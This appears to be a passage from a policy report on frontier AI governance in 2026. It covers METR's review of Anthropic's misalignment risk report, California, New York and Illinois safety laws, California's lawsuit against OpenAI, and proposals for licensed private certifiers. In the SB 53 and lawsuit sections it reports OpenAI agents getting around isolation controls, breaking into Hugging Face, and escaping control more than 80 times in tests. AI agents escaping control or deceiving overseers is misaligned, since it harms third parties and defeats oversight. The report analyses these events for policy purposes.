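METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is the best recent example of what a capable outsider can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR examined Anthropic's reasoning and some of its unpublished material.

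METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk was low, but METR attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than to safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If METR is right, the conclusion could become false as the models improve, even if Anthropic's rules stay the same.

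After seeing the unpublished examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, which is a strong reason to give outside reviewers access to a company's files. Anthropic deserves some credit for opening its files and allowing a critical review. But METR could only publish its opinion. It could not make Anthropic improve its monitoring or delay a model, and an auditor under the White House agreement couldn't either.

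### The dispute over self-policing

Developers have two advantages in writing their own standards. They know the models better than anyone else, and they can rewrite a rule in weeks when a new danger appears. Trump relied on the first when he argued that it would be "very hard" for outsiders to examine such complex systems. METR's review suggests that it is less hard than he claimed if the company cooperates.

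Supporters also value the flexibility. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but found that it left other questions about governing frontier models unanswered. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes a more enthusiastic response from founders and investors at a San Francisco technology event, many of whom stood to gain from lighter rules.

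Some signatories presented the agreement as unfinished. Zuckerberg called it "a start". Amodei warned that AI has "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them "is still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The main argument against letting companies set their own standards is that safety competes with revenue and speed. A developer that delays a model bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers towards unsafe decisions. All three leading developers added provisions about competitors' behaviour to their own rules in the 2025 and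 2026 revisions, which supports his point about the race.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied to such critics that existing laws would already punish companies that neglect security. The courts may soon test that claim. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that the plaintiffs argue the company is not excused just because its agents acted autonomously. A large award might make every developer more careful. But safety advocates answered Sacks that existing laws apply only after the damage is done, and no court could repair the harm from a biological attack.

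The White House is not well placed to supply the missing outside check. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the signing showed that the government was listening to public concern but still believed that regulation holds back innovation. The public seems to want more, since 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The signatories also include major political donors. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. This is a reason to want a supervisor more independent of both the White House and the companies, although it does not prove that the donation influenced the agreement.

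Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Under this modest change, developers would still write their own rules but could no longer withhold a bad audit from the agency.

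## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest frontier developers to have a safety framework and follow it. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delayed its framework and audit requirements until 2028. None of the three laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

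### The shared design

All three laws require a large developer to publish and follow a framework that explains how it will look for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. The developer must also report serious incidents to a state office. If it breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue. A developer may loosen a rule in its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

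*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to check what they say. The text of SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It requires no outside audit and gives no office the power to test a model.

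Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork" of state rules, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises a common model. The second description suits these laws better because New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions word for word. This similarity weakens one argument for the federal bills that would displace state AI laws.

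### SB 53 clause by clause

The full text of California's SB 53 is in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, but only large ones need a framework.

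SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the danger that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law sets how large a disaster must be to fall within this definition, but leaves the developer to decide how likely a disaster may be before the developer has to stop.

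The framework required by SB 53 must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them, which safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews the test results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, incidents, internal governance, how the developer revises the framework, and the risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A large developer therefore can't leave its internal agents out of the framework, and SB 53 has no general research exemption like the one that may protect OpenAI and Anthropic in Europe.

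But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each of these topics. A company that rarely uses outside evaluators could arguably comply by saying so.

The clause on standards is also loosely worded. It requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 doesn't name any of these or specify which should prevail if they conflict, and a developer that follows one isn't presumed to comply with the law. The clause can still make private standards enforceable. If a developer states in its framework that it follows a particular ISO standard, the attorney general can penalise it for departing from that standard, even though legislators never approved the text.

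A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless they were reasonable and the developer made them in good faith.

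A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of the model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

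Under that definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents got around controls meant to isolate them, so the clause on deception might apply. But the state would have to show that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and that this had made a catastrophe more likely.

California's law forbids developers to punish or silence employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager able to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that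 it would have dismissed them anyway. These rights cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The EU's cap of 3% of revenue would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The state penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

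Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but failing to meet them violates SB 53. Federal guidance that is not otherwise binding could thus become binding under California law on a developer that opts into it. This option covers only incident reporting. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

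### What New York changed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had acted. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she approved the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with California's. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version drops the cost test and uses California's definition. The law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*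 (2026).

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than SB 53 in several places. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that it has occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million after the first violation. However, the Act has no whistleblower section.

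The most important addition is a supervisor with its own powers and funding. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers, will run the scheme, and large developers will share the office's costs. They must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This is a form of registration, since the office cannot refuse a model because it is dangerous.

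The office can write rules to carry out the Act and can consider asking for more reports or publications than the Act lists. For example, it could require companies to submit their frameworks in a common format or to publish an account of what went wrong after an incident. It would have more trouble using this power to set a maximum level of risk, because the Act regulates what developers disclose and whether they keep their commitments.

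### Illinois and the auditor's missing standard

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law in early July 2026. It keeps California's framework and New York's 72-hour deadline, and it is the first in the country to require outside audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

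The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of working with people who understand frontier-model safety. It is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can make it work on the premises and restrict note-taking. Its report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

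This is much stricter than the White House agreement, which doesn't define independence or require anyone to publish an audit. It is also closer to Khanna's idea of auditors who report to the government, because the attorney general and the state's emergency agency receive the redacted report, though the Act doesn't clearly entitle them to the full one. The developer still chooses the auditor. The report has to disclose conflicts of interest, but the ban on financial interests doesn't obviously stop an audit firm from selling the same client other services.

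The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to detailed standards that recognised bodies have written over decades. The Act doesn't assign anyone to write equivalent standards for frontier AI, and it doesn't give the emergency agency a general power to make rules. The first audit firms and their clients may therefore decide the standards themselves. The auditors that companies hire under the White House agreement will start a year earlier, so their practices could become "generally accepted" simply because no others exist.

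As under the White House agreement, the developer decides how much risk to tolerate. Its framework might, for example, allow it to release a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, as long as filters block 90% of dangerous requests. An auditor can check whether the filters meet that threshold and recommend better controls, but can't fail the company for setting the threshold too low.

Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack independence or audit experience. A shortage would give developers an excuse for weak audits in the first years, or leave a few firms auditing all the developers.

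Illinois defers to federal rules on different terms than California and New York do. A developer that follows a designated federal text counts as complying with the whole Illinois Act, not just the part on incidents. However, the federal text must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. Executive Order 14409 would not qualify because it does not require developers to undergo audits or report incidents.

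| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |
| Who decides acceptable risk | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Levy on large developers to pay for supervision | No | Yes | Yes |
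| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| What federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act, if they require audits |

### A technical number in a statute

All three laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. Legislators had chosen the threshold to identify the most capable models, but within a year of SB 53 taking effect, many of those models fell below it.

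The laws determine whether a model is covered by adding the operations used in the original training run to those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. If a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. If it used only 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵ and the model would not be covered, even if it was better at designing pathogens. The definitions don't mention the computing used to run an older model that writes training material for a new one, so a developer could argue that this computing doesn't count.

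The laws classify companies and models separately. Kaplan's "most" implies that at least one Claude model passed the threshold, which would make Anthropic a frontier developer that needs a framework. But the framework only has to cover its frontier models. A new model below the threshold needs no transparency report, and the developer doesn't have to report incidents involving it, although the California and Illinois statutes encourage it to. A developer whose models have all stayed below the threshold has no duties under these laws, however capable those models are. In the EU, by contrast, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be well above the threshold for systemic risk.

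California's whistleblower chapter covers "foundation models" of any size, so a safety employee at a frontier developer is still protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from a smaller model. The Illinois version refers back to frontier models, so it appears not to protect reports about smaller ones.

Anthropic publishes risk reports voluntarily, so the gap may make little difference in its case for now. It would matter more for a developer that published only what the law required.

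Each state must pass a new statute to change the number. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can update them. New York's office will make its first recommendations in 2028 and the Illinois agency in 2029. New York's rule-making power probably doesn't extend to changing a figure in the Act itself. If one state changes the number and the others wait, the laws will begin to diverge from the common model that makes them easy to follow.

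SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. A count of operations is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Kaplan disclosed that public estimates of the computing behind Claude had typically been too high, so outsiders may have assumed that SB 53 covered models it didn't. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would cover many of these models, and the $500 million revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. If algorithms keep improving, though, the lower threshold would work only temporarily. A capability test like the NSA's would remain useful longer, but developers couldn't apply it before training.

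### The first year in California

SB 53's first year has produced little public evidence. The Office of Emergency Services must report annually on incidents, and the attorney general on whistleblowers, starting 1 January 2027. The law requires both offices to anonymise and combine the information. Because it covers so few developers, the offices may struggle to report anything useful without revealing whose model was involved.

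The Carnegie study, published on 10 November 2026, treats California as just beginning to implement the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list choices for the state: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They think California will have to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the government is told enough about serious incidents. They still call the law a critical first step, partly because New York and Illinois have already built on it and federal officials can learn from it.

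The careers of people who worked on the study also suggest how small the pool of experts is. One of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is at OpenAI. The state benefits when it hires from this pool, but these moves also mean that the people who interpret the law have often worked with those who must obey it.

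In an early dispute over enforcing a company's own promises, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). Only the attorney general can take such a claim to court under SB 53. The more vaguely a company words its framework, the harder a breach will be to prove, so the law gives lawyers a reason to remove firm commitments before publication.

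### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, did not monitor its experiments properly and gave the public a false picture of how safely it worked. The company told investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, according to the complaint, but it had made only 27 of these cases public.

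The suit appears to rest on older and more general laws than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither that report nor Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so Bonta could still try to cite a breach of SB 53 in his case.

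The older laws offer Bonta better remedies. Under them, he is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides for fines. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he has sued. It would take 200 proven violations to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53, so the fines are probably not his main reason for using the older laws. He also doesn't have to show that the experimental models had passed 10²⁶ operations or that the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

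OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack and to stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If Bonta wins, a judge may have to decide which safeguards are adequate for testing a frontier model, and so set a minimum that California's legislators left out of SB 53.

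Bonta also complained that the extent of the violations was unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". The complaint is awkward for California because OpenAI had been subject to the state's transparency law, SB 53, for most of a year. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from an investigation, not from anything the law had required OpenAI to publish.

### No minimum, but more evidence

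The case against these laws is that a developer can comply with them by following a bad safety framework. It can tolerate a high risk of catastrophe as long as it says so and keeps to its framework, while a developer that promises much more can be fined for falling slightly short. Developers therefore have an incentive to promise less, and the laws guarantee only that they act consistently, which may not keep the public safe.

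Supporters reply that nobody yet knows enough to set a good minimum. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which rules written too early may lock in methods that don't work, while waiting for certainty leaves people exposed. Legislators can compare published frameworks and incident reports, and later require the best practices. The argument has support outside the usual advocates of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. These laws also stop a company from quietly dropping a promise, as companies could under the voluntary commitments of 2023.

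The reply is convincing for a first law, but only if the evidence arrives. California's rules let developers keep the most informative material confidential, define incidents so that a break-in at another company may not count, and leave out many of the models that people most want to know about. None of the three laws sets a date or specifies a finding that would oblige legislators to turn what they learn into a minimum standard. Lowering the threshold for coverage and widening the definition of an incident would improve the evidence without requiring anyone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Illinois has made a start by requiring large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should let researchers compare companies' results.

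## Private certifiers licensed by government

Under a proposal called regulatory markets, a government would state the result it wants and license competing private firms to achieve it, and every developer would have to hire one of them. In a later version, certification is voluntary and developers who obtain it are protected from lawsuits. California drew on both versions in SB 813, a September 2026 law, but legislators removed the protection from lawsuits. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028, but it doesn't specify what standard the auditors should apply.

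### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies law and AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that existing approaches fail because legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad goals into technical requirements quickly enough, while standards bodies, which have more expertise, do not answer to voters.

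Under this plan, the government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as keeping the public confident in road safety. The government then licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve the outcome. A private regulator writes the detailed rules and monitors its clients, and the government can authorise it to collect fines. Developers must sign up with a private regulator but can switch to another. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

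In theory, private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because one that failed to achieve the required outcome would lose its licence. Their fees should also attract investment in better testing tools, which Hadfield and Clark think governments are badly placed to invent.

One application of the plan covers models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The government sets a date for licensing testing companies and a date by which developers must hire a licensed company. A panel of experts judges the applicants against a general principle: their tests should justify high confidence that skilled attackers could not use a model to make dangerous toxins. The panel decides what "high confidence" means and adds more precise requirements as it learns.

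This would let a public body decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision the state laws leave to developers. But the panel would be unelected, and its guiding principle is not much more precise than the wording of the EU's Code of Practice.

It would also be hard to tell a good private regulator from a bad one. A government can compare regulators of car safety within a year or two by counting accidents. But suppose a careless AI regulator doubled the annual chance of a biological attack from 1% to 2%. The chance of ten years without an attack would fall only from 90% to 82%, so the government probably wouldn't notice. It would have to judge regulators by their methods instead of their results, which would take much of the expertise that governments are supposed to lack.

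### Certification in return for a liability shield

Dean Ball turned the idea into a voluntary scheme while he was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification of AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private certifiers that are technically competent and independent of the industry. The commission would have no broad power to make rules. At federal level, its members might include the director of NIST and people chosen by Congress and the president.

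Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer may apply to any of them, or to none. If it applies, the certifier checks whether it meets the standards and audits it once a year. The certificate covers the whole company, so the certifier would also examine capable models that fall below a computing threshold.

In return, nobody can sue a certified developer in tort (for compensation for wrongful harm) over what its customers do with its models. If a criminal used a certified model to defraud pensioners, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. This protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also does not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still have faced lawsuits over the break-in at Hugging Face.

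A certifier can withdraw the shield from a client that stops meeting its standards. The commission audits the certifiers and can revoke the licence of one that behaves negligently, for example by ignoring its clients' breaches. Every client of that certifier then loses its shield, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball calls this a "blunt instrument" and intends it to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

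Ball defends the shield by comparing AI developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue just because the criminal used a phone. He argues that without it, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first real standards for AI. But a developer can do more about misuse than a telephone company. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks that only the developer can take primary responsibility for. The shield would also leave victims with nothing if the criminal had no money.

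Ball suggests milder versions of the shield that would partly answer this objection. It could apply only to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless a victim proved otherwise.

The two plans differ most on who decides how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark give the decision to the government. Ball leaves it largely to the certifiers, who would be judging companies that pay them, though he expects that legislators could set targets once they have more data.

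### A choice between two certifiers

Suppose a developer expects the shield to save it $30 million in damages and legal fees. Meeting a strict certifier's demands, such as extra testing and a later release, would cost $20 million, while meeting a lenient certifier's demands would cost $5 million. If both certificates were equally secure, the developer would gain $10 million from the strict one and $25 million from the lenient one, so it would choose the lenient one.

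Now suppose that the state voids the lenient certificate with probability *p*, and that the developer then loses the whole shield. In millions of dollars, the strict choice pays better only when

30 − 20 > 30(1 − *p*) − 5

which means when *p* is above one half. At a probability of 20%, the lenient certificate is still worth $19 million. The state would have to void lenient certificates more often than not.

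The break-even probability is the difference between the two certifiers' costs divided by the value of the shield, here 15/30, or 50%. If the shield were worth $60 million, a probability above 25% would be enough. A more generous shield therefore makes developers easier to discipline, but victims give up larger claims.

A probability of one half is hard to reach because the state must both discover the leniency and act on it. If audits exposed a lenient certifier 60% of the time, and the commission revoked its licence in 60% of those cases, the certifier would lose its licence only 36% of the time.

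Ball's collective penalty makes a lenient certifier riskier for each client as more clients join. Suppose each client has an independent 20% chance of causing a failure that leads the commission to revoke the certifier's licence. The chance that at least one client causes such a failure is 49% with three clients and 59% with four. The fourth client would therefore make the strict certifier the better choice for all of them. However, the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would remove protection from most of the industry at once.

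The example leaves out some benefits of choosing a strict certifier. A bank might pay more for a model with a respected certificate, and an insurer might charge the developer less. A strict certifier could also find a fault that would have cost the developer far more than $20 million. But the example also assumes that the developer loses its protection for harm that has already happened. If it lost protection only for future harm, as Ball's wording would allow, it could simply move to another certifier.

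Certifiers also need the right incentives. *Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory study of regulatory markets, warns against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Under that scheme, AI companies would learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators were looking, and regulators would have less reason to develop better tests. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

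### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Since the 1970s, the main American agencies have charged the issuers of the bonds they rate. Ratings also have legal effects. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings from recognised agencies to decide how much capital stockbrokers had to hold.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and needed high ratings to sell them. A bank could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary view and hire the one with the most favourable. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

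More competition might have made things worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two largest, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave company bonds higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Regulatory markets could have the same problem, because they depend on competition to keep private regulators efficient.

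Congress gave the SEC more power to supervise credit rating agencies in 2006, but barred it from regulating their methods. Ball also wants few restrictions on how AI certifiers work. The SEC could revoke an agency's registration, but did not do so to any of the three large agencies after the 2008 crash. Investors and regulators relied on all three, so removing one would itself have been disruptive.

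### The PIP breast implants

The European Union's system for certifying medical devices grew out of its 1985 approach to product safety. A manufacturer of a high-risk device chooses and pays a private certifier that a national government has approved, called a notified body. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland for its breast implants.

PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. It did not have the implants examined or inspect PIP's business records, which would have shown what silicone the company was buying. The French medical regulator discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010. By then, surgeons had put PIP implants into about 300,000 women worldwide.

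In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might be defective. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent, though the company said PIP had deceived it. The EU has since required unannounced visits.

The certifier had followed a procedure that a dishonest client could prepare for. An AI developer could similarly deceive a certifier by submitting a safer version of a model than the one its staff were using. The fraud also suggests that governments should keep some of their own inspectors, because it was a public agency that finally looked at the silicone.

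### Why electrical testing worked better

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the best-known example of successful private certification. The engineer William Merrill founded it in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who were worried about new electric wiring. UL wrote safety standards and tested products against them. Its mark became a normal requirement for electrical goods in the United States, largely because insurers, shops and local building inspectors asked for it.

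UL also charges the manufacturers it checks, so payment by the client does not always make a certifier unreliable. Several conditions helped keep UL reliable. Its original backers lost money when a badly tested product started a fire. Thousands of manufacturers needed its mark, so it could withstand losing any one of them. Its inspectors visit factories without warning. Electrical faults are also common enough for engineers to trace their causes and improve the tests.

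UL has made mistakes. Federal Pacific Electric obtained UL approval for its circuit breakers by deception, as the manufacturer's new owner disclosed in 1980. But other laboratories and fire investigators could test the breakers themselves, which outsiders usually cannot do with an unreleased AI model.

Certifying frontier AI is more like rating credit than certifying electrical goods, because a certifier would depend on only a few clients. A certifier with two frontier developers as clients might lose half its income if one left. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a federal proposal that also relies on private assessors, puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. It suggests that with so few to assess, the government might do the work faster and more independently than private assessors.

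Insurers could become as important for AI as they were for electrical goods. In a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, a speaker from Fathom linked independent verification to eligibility for insurance. But if a full liability shield prevented victims from suing a certified developer over misuse, the developer's insurer would have no such claims to pay and little reason to care whether the certifier had tested for misuse properly.

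### The defenders' replies

Supporters can answer that licensed certifiers would face controls that rating agencies largely escaped. Ball proposes regular public audits of certifiers, rules requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, and a limit on how many staff may come from the industry. Ball would also bar people who had recently worked for a frontier developer from sitting on a certifier's board. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but certifiers would still depend on fees from the companies they certify.

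Defenders also argue that critics should compare certification with the existing alternatives. Lawsuits are slow, and Ball cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims. Government testers have problems too, such as CAISI's small budget and frequent changes of director. Supervising three or four certifiers might require fewer government experts than testing every model, although those experts would need to be skilled enough to spot a bad test.

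A government could also keep private certifiers but stop developers from choosing them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, tested this approach with pollution audits. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when they were actually above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

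A government could do the same for AI by charging all developers a levy and assigning the certifiers itself. This would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but certifiers could still compete for licences by developing better tests. The scheme would work best if certification were compulsory, since developers might not volunteer to be assessed by a certifier they could not choose.

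### What became of SB 813

California's version began in March 2025 as a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sponsored by Fathom (Fathom, 2026). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model or application. The state attorney general would have chosen the certifiers. This immunity was broader than Ball's because it covered more than misuse by customers.

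Legislators weakened the shield within weeks. The version from that May gave a certified developer only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators later removed the shield altogether. For a time, the bill would have created a state commission to designate "independent verification organizations", which would set voluntary standards and certify developers, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney. The final version dropped the commission and had the existing Government Operations Agency designate the organizations instead. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August 2026, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September.

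The enacted text, on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page, requires the agency to set criteria for designating the organisations. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An organisation may charge the companies it assesses market rates, but its pay may not depend on the result, and it must be independent of those companies in its operations and management. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

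No developer has to hire a licensed certifier. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can show the audit to a jury as evidence of care, but the jury can still find the developer liable. Victims keep their right to sue, and developers get much less in return for taking part than they would if the audit were conclusive.

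| | Regulatory markets | Opt-in certification with a shield | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who decides acceptable risk? | Government | Mostly the certifier | Not settled by the law |
| Who writes the technical detail and tests? | Private regulator | Certifier | Verification organisation |
| Who pays for the checks? | Developer | Developer | Developer, if it hires one |
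| What can a careless checker lose? | Its licence | Its licence and its clients' shields | Its designation |

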